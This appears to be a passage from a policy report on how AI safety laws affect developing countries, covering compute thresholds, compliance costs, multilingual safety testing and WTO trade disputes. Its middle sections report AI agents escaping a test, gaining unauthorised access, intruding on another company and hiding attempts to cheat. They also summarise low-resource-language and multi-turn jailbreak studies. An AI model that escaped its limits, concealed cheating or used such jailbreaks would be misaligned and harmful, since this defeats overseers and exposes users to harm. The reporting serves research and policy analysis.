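Suppose a start-up in Nairobi takes the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of Swahili. This training uses 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2 percent of the amount that would make the start-up responsible. To reach that amount, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which is almost certainly far more Swahili text than exists in digital form.

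A stricter rule applies if the original developer has not disclosed its training compute and the start-up cannot estimate it. The limit for a lower-tier model is then a third of 10^23 FLOP. The Nairobi company would reach that after training on about 80 billion tokens, so the developer's failure to disclose could make the start-up's threshold 63 times lower. Even then, the start-up's duties would cover only its own changes and the data it added. A company that exceeds the limit with an upper-tier model also takes on the evaluation and risk duties.

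California and New York have a simpler rule for companies that adapt existing models. Their definitions of a frontier developer cover a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A start-up that fine-tunes a frontier model with far fewer operations does not become a frontier developer.

### Exporters to the European Union

A company that sells an AI product in the EU can be responsible for a model it did not make. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product for the EU market. The developer is normally responsible for the model, but if it has clearly excluded use in the EU, responsibility passes to the company selling the product.

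This could be expensive for a software company in São Paulo that builds on a model whose developer keeps it out of the European market. The company would have to document how the model was trained and what data went into it, which it may be unable to find out. If the model was in the upper tier, the company would also have to evaluate it for systemic risks. It would probably switch to another model or stay out of the European market. The company would still lose customers because of the rule, even though the threshold did not stop it from training a model.

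Many more exporters will face the EU's separate rules for high-risk products, which depend on what a system does rather than how powerful it is. They cover uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

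A Kenyan company with €2 million in annual revenue that sold a credit-scoring system in Spain could pay about €360,000 to comply, or 18 percent of that revenue, using the upper figures from the 2021 impact assessment. It could face this cost even though no frontier model is involved. The amendment allows smaller firms simpler documentation and proportionate quality management, but White & Case warns that many of the substantive requirements remain. Exporters who complain about "AI safety rules" may well mean these costs, which raising a compute threshold would not reduce.

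### Countries that copy foreign laws

A government can create similar costs at home by adopting the European approach. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on high-risk ones, with fines of up to 50 million reais for each violation. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a similar law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026.

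The Brazilian bill and Vietnam's law both apply to companies that supply or use AI in sensitive areas, well beyond frontier developers. The Brazilian bill would also require developers to pay copyright holders whose work they use for training. Local developers would have to pay this too, with less money than Google. Vietnam's law provides for a national AI development fund, which could offset some of the burden on domestic firms if the government finances it properly.

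The cost of copying a foreign law depends on which part a government adopts. A Brazilian version of California's 10^26 threshold would place duties on a few foreign developers and probably on no Brazilian company. A version of the EU's high-risk rules would apply to Brazilian banks, hospitals and software companies as soon as it took effect. Brazil would also need many more regulators to enforce it, since checking hundreds of products is more work than reading reports from a handful of laboratories.

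Testing requirements can also keep developers out of small markets. Suppose that Rwanda required its own external evaluation of every frontier model, at The Future Society's price of €138,000. A developer that expected to earn €100,000 a year there would lose money on the first year's sales and might not offer the model. The requirement would then harm users in Rwanda, who would have to go without it. Brazil could impose the same test with much less risk because it has far more customers. A small country can reduce the risk by accepting tests that developers have already carried out for other regulators.

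### Do compute thresholds block local innovation?

Gupta and Reddie make the strongest version of the claim in *The LLM Mirage*, arguing that compute thresholds "become a barrier to entry for local innovation" in the Global South when they trigger oversight. They add that large firms can absorb the costs of reporting, maintaining secure facilities and working with evaluators, while smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot.

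The second point is sound, and The Future Society's nearly flat cost figures support it. The first point does not follow from the second, because a threshold exempts every developer below it. A start-up in Lagos that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP has no duties under any of the compute thresholds in these four laws. If legislators removed the thresholds and required every developer to evaluate its models, the start-up would be much worse off.

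The claim holds only if local companies are crossing the thresholds, avoiding useful work to stay below them, or losing access to models because of them. Gupta and Reddie give no example of such a company and no figures for its costs. Avoidance is unlikely at the upper end, because a developer that can spend tens of millions of euros on training has little reason to accept a weaker model to save one million.

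Their argument is stronger for the chip quotas in the withdrawn American diffusion rule, which they discuss alongside thresholds for models. Once a country had used up its quota, a local company could not have placed another large order, however much testing or paperwork it did. A threshold for safety duties only adds a cost. Treating both as one "compute-centric" policy makes the threshold look as restrictive as the quota.

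The EU's lower tier is a partial exception, because even small companies can reach its threshold. The Commission's examples include a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that passed 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens. A university spin-off in Chile could do the same. Its duties would be light, but it would need a lawyer who understands European copyright law, and that lawyer would charge it as much as they would charge OpenAI.

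Fixed thresholds will also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. The Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology changes, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027. If legislators ignore the advice, a threshold that covers a handful of very large companies today could cover dozens of ordinary ones in the 2030s. Epoch AI has projected how many models will pass various thresholds and notes that such analysis is still scarce, so governments are setting thresholds with little idea of whom they will cover later.

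Gupta and Reddie also object that thresholds overlook smaller systems that can do harm, such as surveillance tools sold to governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. This criticism is serious but hard to reconcile with the complaint about barriers, because lowering the threshold to catch those systems would also bring in more local developers. Rules based on use, like the EU's high-risk rules, would target surveillance tools more precisely but impose costs on the companies that sell them.

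Research on other industries gives some reason to doubt that safety rules greatly harm innovation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed regulation often helps technological progress, and cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. An established factory that fits a filter is also in a different position from a start-up deciding whether to enter a market, so these findings apply better to incumbents than to newcomers.

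### Power, computing, finance and skills

The cost of compliance can be compared with other obstacles to building a model, such as the cost of computing power. The 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier needs about 3.5 million hours on H100 chips, which cost about $8.8 million to rent at $2.50 an hour.

- **Finance:** A developer that borrows this sum for a year at 20 percent pays about $1.8 million in interest, while a competitor that borrows at 8 percent pays $0.7 million. The difference is about $1.1 million.
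- **Power:** At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a developer running its own chips would use about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours. Electricity from the grid at 10 cents costs $0.5 million, while diesel power at 40 cents costs $2.1 million. The difference is about $1.6 million.

The interest rates and power prices are illustrative, and few developers would run a whole data centre on diesel. Still, the extra cost of either borrowing or power is about as large as the entire estimated compliance cost for a 10^25 FLOP model. The developer would pay both extra costs even though its model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the compliance threshold.

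Lack of computing power is an even larger obstacle. A 2024 analysis by the UN Development Programme and Zindi, a network of African data scientists, found that only about 5 percent of AI practitioners in Africa had the computing power they needed. Most practitioners were far from being able to train a model that any safety law covers.

The duties on frontier developers matter even less to hospitals, schools and small businesses that only want to use AI. They need electricity, an affordable connection, a model that works in their language and someone who can fit it into their work. Those duties add almost nothing to the price of the first three.

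Safety rules can noticeably worsen only one shortage, that of skilled staff. The Future Society's estimate includes two specialist researchers at more than €400,000 a year each. A company in Accra would pay local staff less, but it might have only two people with the right training. For several months they would be testing the model instead of improving it. The government would also be looking for people with the same training to staff its regulator.

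## What do developing countries risk if frontier AI is not controlled?

People elsewhere can use frontier models to attack a country that trains none, and that country can also suffer if a developer loses control of a model. Safety duties on frontier developers therefore protect such countries at little cost to them. For example, a test in California that stops a dangerous release also protects Ugandans. The value of this protection depends on how exposed poorer countries are and whether the safeguards work in their languages.

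### Accidents that cross borders

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example of this exposure so far. Between May and July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got round the limits of an OpenAI test, gained unauthorised internet and administrator access, and entered Hugging Face's systems. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined, using an internal software tool that was not designed for communication between agents. Some hid their attempts to cheat on the test.

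The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the breach, releasing it two days before the Security Council met in September. According to the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the breach combined three things that researchers had feared could make humans lose control of an AI system: agents with the wrong goal, enough skill to pursue it, and surroundings that did not stop them. The immediate lesson was that the people involved had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods may produce agents that pursue their own aims, break safety rules they understand and cover up what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

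Neither account mentions a victim in a developing country, so the danger to Kenya or Bangladesh is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The failure did not depend on where the victim was, and the Panel warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. Hugging Face is a technology company with engineers who understand AI agents. A district hospital with one computer technician would probably have taken longer to notice and remove the intruders.

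### Weaker defences

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found the Global South "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because local institutions have limited capacity to withstand and repair damage. It also cited reliance on foreign software and gaps in data that make AI systems perform worse in local conditions. The Panel did not measure these causes, so its report is better evidence that the Global South is more vulnerable than of how much more vulnerable it is.

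Offensive capability is easier to measure. According to the same report, the best score on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents must reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in about a year. Training a security specialist takes longer. The tools help defenders too. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. But, as with the flaws that Mythos found, repairs to widely used software don't protect a ministry whose land registry runs on software from a local firm that has since closed.

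Governance figures also suggest that developing countries are less prepared, though they are a poor substitute for figures on cyber-defence. The Scientific Panel cites the UN's trade and development body, which counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, though a country without one may still have a good cybersecurity agency. The Panel also judged that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

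Developing countries depend on decisions that a few companies make. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 percent of these models, and the companies largely decide which safeguards to add and when a model is safe enough to release. Some laws require disclosures, but the Panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It concluded that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Zambia's government, for example, can neither inspect the models nor fine the companies, so it has more to gain than most from a testing requirement that another government enforces.

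The Panel's second brief, published in November, found that countries can build useful AI capacity with narrow systems or adapted open-weight models, and can "sidestep many AI risks" while they do so, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). This is true of risks that come from a country's own use of AI. A health ministry that uses a small model to sort X-rays avoids the dangers of giving an autonomous agent access to patients' records. But the ministry could still be attacked by someone abroad who has a frontier model, and the brief also calls for effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment.

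### Do safeguards work outside English?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but much of this training is in English. "Low-resource" languages, such as isiZulu and Yoruba, have little machine-readable text for training. If a model understands such a language well enough to answer but has not learned to refuse harmful requests in it, speakers of that language get less protection. Everyone else is less protected too, because an attacker can use a translation program to write requests in that language.

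In 2023, Deng and colleagues put harmful requests in Kiswahili to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original free version of ChatGPT, and got harmful answers 83 percent of the time. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) reports that figure and tests some of the same requests on newer commercial models. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) test open-weight models.

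| Study | Models | Languages | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Dunaiski, single requests | Seven commercial models | English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa, isiZulu | 47 | Harmful answers under 10%, except DeepSeek (13.0% in Kiswahili, 17.4% in isiZulu) |
| Marx and Dunaiski, longer conversations | Same | Same | 55 conversations | Harmful answers in 53–84% of cases in English and 42–71% in Kiswahili, depending on the model |
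| Ifebi and colleagues | Three small open-weight models | 18, from English to Guaraní | 385 | For Llama, compliance of about 8% in the best-resourced languages and over 70% in the poorly resourced ones |
| Vij and colleagues | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | English and nine others, including Kiswahili | Up to 699 per language | Acceptable answers averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other |

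Commercial developers seem to have fixed most of the fault that Deng and colleagues found, at least for single translated requests. Longer conversations still defeated the safeguards more often than not, but they also did so in English, so the weakness is more general than specific to African languages. These conversations came from a collection that had already worked against some model, so their success rates are higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also old by 2026 standards.

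Part of the apparent safety in isiXhosa and isiZulu came from bad translation. Machine-translated conversations often produced harmless nonsense. When Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers correct the wording and carry on the conversation themselves, the share of harmful output rose from 49 to 62 percent in isiZulu and from 46 to 58 percent in isiXhosa. An automated test can therefore make a model look safer in these languages than it is.

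*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) put 400 prompts to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Most of the models refused less often in the two Nigerian languages, and more attacks succeeded. Where a model understood little but seemed safe, this was mostly because it failed to engage with the request. This safety is likely to disappear as models get better at Yoruba, unless developers improve the safeguards at the same time.

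The small open-weight models did much worse than the commercial ones. This matters in poorer countries because these are the models a start-up in Lagos can afford to run and adapt, and their developers cannot correct copies already downloaded. The results of Ifebi and colleagues need some caution because they translated each answer back into English by machine and counted it as compliance unless an automated judge classified it as a refusal, so a muddled and useless answer could count. Still, bad scoring alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 8 percent to over 70 percent.

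To find out why refusals fail, the same researchers trained simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. For languages such as Hindi and Indonesian, the classifiers usually succeeded even when the model went on to comply, so the information was present in the model but did not lead to a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the signal had nearly vanished in the later stages of processing. The failure in languages like Hindi may be fairly easy to fix, since the developer only has to link the existing signal to refusal. Fixing the failure in Yoruba and Zulu probably requires much more text in those languages, and people who can write and check it.

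Some of that work has begun. *AfriGuard* (2026) introduces a dataset for testing whether models recognise and refuse unsafe requests in African languages. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compares ways of training a small model to refuse in Hausa, and points out that ideas of what is harmful also differ between cultures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade in lower-resource languages. That paper covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as well as cyber risks, so the Forum is treating language as part of frontier risk.

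### Kenya's part in joint testing

Singapore led the study by Vij and colleagues, a joint exercise by national AI institutes and government offices. The other participants were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The group translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and native speakers checked the translations. A third model judged the answers, and human reviewers from the institutes then judged them again.

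Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result. In at least one of the two models, only about half the answers to jailbreaking attempts in Kiswahili were acceptable, and Japanese and Korean did about as badly. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, depending on the type of harm, so a Kenyan ministry that chose between them on their English scores could easily pick the wrong one.

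The human reviewers proved necessary. In six of the ten languages, the automated judge disagreed with them in more than 5 percent of cases, and in Japanese in almost 19 percent. In the most common disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the automated judge accepted the response because of the warning. A laboratory in San Francisco can buy more computing power to run such tests, but it still needs Kiswahili speakers to catch this error, and Kenya could supply them more easily than the richer participants.

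The exercise has acknowledged limits. Most results come from a single run with few reviewers, the models are well behind the frontier, and the published scores do not show which model is which. The main aim was to work out a common method. The institutes have since worked together on testing AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third round, again with Kenya, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Fraud is an obvious priority for Kenya, and the Scientific Panel cites scams on East African mobile-money platforms as an example of misuse that existing safeguards may not fit.

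Kenya is the only African participant in either exercise. Other governments could start smaller. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel's second brief recommends developing test sets with native speakers so that countries can see how systems perform in their own languages. A few hundred good questions in Wolof would cost very little compared with a data centre, and Senegal could reuse them on every new model.

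### Does frontier risk crowd out local harms?

Many critics of the frontier agenda think it focuses on the wrong dangers. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They blamed this harm on the choices of people and companies, and wanted regulation to hold those companies accountable.

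*Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that an outsourcing firm working for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that made ChatGPT safer for its users, but the work harmed the labellers psychologically. No evaluation of the finished model would reveal that harm.

Other local harms are already large. The Scientific Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. It also reports that AI has expanded governments' capacity to monitor whole populations, and that biased systems disproportionately affect communities outside the rich world. None of these harms requires a frontier model. Gupta and Reddie make the same point when they object that compute thresholds overlook surveillance tools.

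Staff time is limited in a small ministry. An official who spends a month studying tests for biological weapons cannot spend that time checking the algorithm that decides who receives a cash grant. Donors may also fund only the work on biological weapons, because it protects them too.

The number of people harmed so far is a poor guide to how much attention frontier risk deserves. A cyberattack that shuts down a national payment system could affect millions of people in a day, but unlike deepfakes, it has no victims to count until it happens. The Scientific Panel calls this an "evidence dilemma": by the time policymakers have the evidence they want, it may be too late to act on it. This is a reason to prepare for frontier risks before anyone can count the damage. It doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget, and the Panel has not estimated the probability of such an attack.

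Some measures serve both purposes, which makes the choice less stark. Governments can design incident reporting to cover both an agent that escapes its test and a chatbot that leaks patients' records. In the joint exercises, the same institutes tested for privacy and fraud risks as well as cybersecurity. In the Nigerian study, researchers testing for dangerous answers in general found that cultural stereotyping was the type of harm that most often got past the safeguards in Pidgin. Gebru and her co-authors themselves wanted companies to disclose their training data and how they build their models, which would help people test for either kind of risk.

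The Bridgetown summit, which Barbados and the UN held on 23 November 2026, aimed to close the gap between rising risks and many countries' ability to respond, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants wanted support for keeping frontier models under human control, as well as stronger institutions in the Global South to manage AI risks.

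How much the two agendas overlap depends on the details of the rules. A credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects women in Nairobi would not count as a critical safety incident under California's law. A reporting system that served Kenya would have to accept complaints about ordinary products, in Kiswahili, from people who are not engineers. The overlap is smallest for surveillance and labour abuse. A camera network that identifies protesters may be working as the government that bought it intended, in which case the government has no incident to report. An outside tester can measure how accurately the network recognises faces, but only a court or a legislature can decide whether the police should have it. Finding out what data labellers are paid requires a labour inspection.

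## How did earlier disputes separate safety rules from protectionism?

Governments were arguing about whether safety rules hid trade barriers long before frontier AI models existed. In 2025, the G77's ministers warned that environmental measures must not become "a disguised restriction on international trade", a phrase borrowed from trade law. It appears in the preamble to the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

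### The tests in trade law

The agreement covers technical regulations, meaning compulsory rules about a product's characteristics or the way its maker produces it. A government that writes one has to meet several conditions:

- It must treat imported products no worse than "like" domestic products, or like products from any other country.
- The rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as health, safety or national security, given the risks if the aim is not met.
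- Except in emergencies, it must leave a reasonable interval between publishing the rule and enforcing it, so that foreign producers, particularly those in developing countries, can adapt.

The second condition covers rules made "with a view to or with the effect of" creating unnecessary obstacles, so a complaining government does not have to prove intent to protect domestic firms, which is the hardest part of a protectionism charge.

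Under the agreement, members should also take account of developing countries' needs and give them technical help on request. They should not expect developing countries to adopt international standards that are inappropriate to their development. This provision is a legal version of the "policy space" that the G77 wants for AI.

### Indonesia's clove cigarettes

In 2009 the US Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as fruit, spice and clove because they appealed to young people, but it exempted menthol. Clove cigarettes came mainly from Indonesia, while American factories made most menthol cigarettes, which accounted for over a quarter of all cigarettes smoked in the country. Indonesia began a WTO case in April 2010, according to the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes*.

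A panel heard the case first, and the WTO's Appellate Body gave the final ruling in April 2012. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* explains, the judges first had to decide whether clove and menthol cigarettes were "like" products. The panel had let the ban's health purpose guide its answer. The Appellate Body held that likeness depends on how much products compete, judged by their physical characteristics, uses, tariff classification and appeal to consumers. The judges were not persuaded by the United States' argument that people smoke menthol cigarettes to satisfy an addiction and clove cigarettes for pleasure.

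A rule may lawfully hurt imports more than like domestic goods if the difference comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States said it exempted menthol cigarettes from its flavour ban because banning them would create a black market and overwhelm the health system with addicted smokers. The Appellate Body doubted this, because those smokers could still get nicotine from ordinary cigarettes. It added that menthol hides the harshness of tobacco smoke just as clove does, which was the reason for banning flavours. The United States therefore lost the discrimination claim.

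Indonesia failed to prove that the ban was unnecessary. The panel accepted that reducing youth smoking was a legitimate aim, and Indonesia could not show that the ban would do nothing toward that aim or that a milder measure would work as well. Indonesia did win its claim about timing. The ban took effect after three months, but WTO members had agreed in 2001 that a reasonable interval is normally at least six, and the United States failed to justify the shorter one.

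The exemption for menthol made the ban unlawful. Congress could have fixed the discrimination by banning both products or allowing both, but did neither. In April 2014, American lawyers argued in USTR's *United States* (2014) that further research on menthol had shown a legitimate distinction between the two. By then, Indonesia had asked for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions.

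The two governments settled that October. Under USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and Indonesia, Washington promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against Indonesian cigars and to consider favourably a request for tariff relief on car wiring. It also agreed not to start a WTO case over Indonesia's ban on exporting mineral ores, as Indonesia then applied it. Barnes Richardson's *US and Indonesia Clove Cigarette Dispute Settled* (2014) reports that the American ban on clove cigarettes remained in place.

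Winning the case therefore gave Indonesia's government some bargaining power but did not get its clove cigarette makers back into the American market. A smaller country would probably have got less, because few American exporters would notice if a country like Malawi withdrew its trade concessions to the United States.

### The same tests applied to the EU's AI Act

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade in November 2021. The following March, China objected there that the definition of AI was too broad and that regulators should not have access to source code. The EU replied that its definition built on an internationally recognised one and that regulators would have to give reasons before seeing any code. By mid-2025, governments had notified more than 500 rules on digital products and raised formal concerns about roughly 50. This process lets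 governments outside the EU comment on a European draft while lawmakers can still change it, but the discussions tend to be superficial, and governments often settle the harder points in private.

The Act's evaluation duties for models above 10^25 FLOP would probably survive a discrimination claim like Indonesia's. The threshold is the same for European and foreign developers. Most models above it are American or Chinese, so imports bear most of the burden, but that is allowed if the threshold reflects a real difference in risk. The duties would be harder to defend if a European model just below the threshold were as good at hacking as a foreign one just above it and the Commission left the European model out of the upper tier. That would look much like the US exemption for menthol cigarettes. The Commission can avoid this by using its power to place models below the threshold in the upper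 tier, provided it applies the power to European developers too.

Only foreign developers have to appoint a representative in the EU. This difference has an ordinary justification, since a regulator in Brussels cannot easily serve papers on a company in Bengaluru that has no European office.

To show that the EU's rules are stricter than necessary, a complaining government would need to propose a milder measure that protects Europeans equally well. The best candidate is accepting tests that a developer has already passed elsewhere. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to do this "whenever possible" if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as their own. If the EU refused a sound evaluation from Singapore and made the developer repeat it, that refusal would be easier to challenge than the duty to test. The EU gave developers enough notice, because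 the duties for general-purpose models began more than a year after it published the Act.

All of this assumes that an AI model is a product, but the agreement excludes services. A hospital scanner that contains AI is clearly a product, but a chatbot that runs on American servers and answers users in Madrid looks more like a service, which would put it under a separate WTO agreement. Under that agreement, a government promises equal treatment only in the service sectors it has listed, subject to any conditions it has set, and the rules against unnecessary obstacles are much less developed. Lawyers also disagree about whether a model's level of risk counts as a product characteristic. A developer in Nairobi that sells access over the internet may therefore be unable to use the tests that helped Indonesia.

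National security causes a further problem. The agreement on technical barriers treats it as a legitimate aim and lets members withhold information if they consider that disclosure would harm their essential security interests. The WTO's main agreement on goods also lets a government take action it "considers necessary" for its security in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel decided that judges may check whether such an emergency exists, but the United States maintains that each government decides this for itself. When China brought a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

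The WTO's Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

In a current dispute over European cybersecurity law, China told a WTO meeting on services that the EU was using cybersecurity as a pretext, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows trade talks for developing countries. China objected to the inclusion of "non-technical risks" in a draft law covering 18 sectors. The draft would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity risks, according to Feng (2026), in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*. The EU may have good reason to worry about a supplier whose government can order it to spy. But a rule based on origin needs stronger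 evidence than one based on testing, because a company that fails a technical test can fix its product and try again, while even the safest company from a listed country cannot satisfy a rule based on origin.

### Aflatoxin and the forecast that failed

Aflatoxins are poisons that certain moulds produce in crops such as groundnuts and maize, and they can cause liver cancer. In the late 1990s the EU planned a common limit that was much stricter than the international standard. A World Bank study, *A race to the top?* (Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh, 2001), estimated that African exports of nuts, cereals and dried fruit to Europe would be 64 percent, or $670 million a year, lower under the EU limit than under the international standard. The stricter limit would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or about one death every two years in a population of 380 million, roughly that of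 the EU at the time.

If the forecast was right, Europe was doing great harm to poor farmers for almost no benefit. The forecast combined an exact figure for African losses with a tiny figure for European gains, and neither depended on showing that European officials had protectionist motives.

The common limit took effect in 2002, so economists could later check its effects. Xiong and Beghin (2010), in *Aflatoxin Redux*, studied exports of three groundnut products from nine African countries to thirteen EU members and Switzerland between 1989 and 2006. For edible groundnuts, the common limit was 2 parts per billion of the most toxic aflatoxin, compared with roughly 10 under the international standard. The importing countries' earlier limits had ranged from 1 to 25, so the common limit was stricter for most of them but looser for a few.

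An earlier version of *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (2012) found no significant effect on trade in most of its estimates, and the published version reached the same conclusion. The amount each African country could supply did affect exports.

Xiong and Beghin also worked out why a companion study of groundnuts by the World Bank team had found such a large effect. That team had only one reading of each European country's limit and had to assume it stayed the same for ten years. As a result, the team could not separate the effect of a strict limit from other reasons a country might buy few African groundnuts. When Xiong and Beghin ignored those other differences between importers, they got a similar result for edible groundnuts and groundnut oil, with a 10 percent stricter limit cutting exports by nearly 10 percent, but the effect disappeared once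 they accounted for the differences.

The earlier study had also dropped every case in which two countries did not trade. Such cases made up 88 percent of the later study's records for edible groundnuts. Without them, a study cannot show whether a rule stops new exporters from starting, which is the concern behind complaints about barriers to entry.

The effect was most likely small because something else was already holding exporters back. Xiong and Beghin point to problems in farming and storage. They cite Diaz Rios and Jaffee's *Barrier, catalyst, or distraction?*, among other sources, as evidence that some African shipments exceeded even the looser international limit. A stricter limit makes no difference to a shipment that would have failed anyway. Another explanation is that the rule may have raised costs while making European shoppers more willing to buy African groundnuts, though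 Xiong and Beghin thought it far-fetched that the two effects would cancel out exactly.

Four of the later study's 36 estimates showed harm, all for groundnut oil, and the study did not cover cereals or dried fruit, so it does not prove that the limit was harmless. Small farmers can also lose sales to larger ones without national export figures falling. In a model by Agyekum, tighter European limits reduced sales by the United States and other exporters but increased China's, so the same rule may hurt some suppliers and help their competitors.

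Forecasts of how much AI rules will harm developing countries could be wrong in the same way. The available estimates predict how much a developer would spend on compliance, but the harm depends on whether the rule is what stops the developer. At present, shortages of chips, power and finance usually stop developers in poorer countries first. If those shortages eased in a city such as Accra, the same testing bill could become the main obstacle, so a finding of little harm in 2027 might not hold in 2035.

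A forecast also needs a realistic baseline. The World Bank team compared the new limits with a hypothetical Europe that followed the international standard, which was looser than most European countries' existing limits. Estimating the cost of the EU's AI Act by comparing it with no regulation could be a similar mistake, because customers such as banks would demand some testing anyway.

A trade forecast for AI will be harder to check, because customs officers record groundnut shipments but nobody keeps a comparable record of AI services sold across borders. The harm is also harder to estimate. A laboratory can measure aflatoxin in parts per billion and estimate the cancers it causes, but no one has a reliable death rate for loss of control of an AI system. Tests of frontier models protect Africans as well as Europeans, whereas the aflatoxin limit protected European consumers.

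### The nuclear bargain

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered technology in return for restraint. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, with attention to the needs of developing areas.

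India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The test showed that a buyer could turn civilian technology into a bomb. In 1975, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. Their meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

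The suppliers agreed to export listed goods only under inspection and to take special care with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. They had a sound technical reason. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, but enriching to 4 percent takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90. A country with a large civilian enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a weapon than one would guess from the percentages.

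In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules again. It began controlling exports of goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, and its members agreed to stop selling reactors and fuel to countries other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless those countries opened all their nuclear sites to inspection.

Many developing countries felt that the suppliers had changed the terms of the treaty without them. It had promised exchange, but a group that most of them did not belong to now decided how much to allow. Non-aligned governments have complained for decades about "undue restrictions" on peaceful nuclear trade, and China made a similar complaint about technology in general in its 2021 resolution at the UN General Assembly. In 1998, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid" because it permanently allowed only five countries to have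 nuclear weapons.

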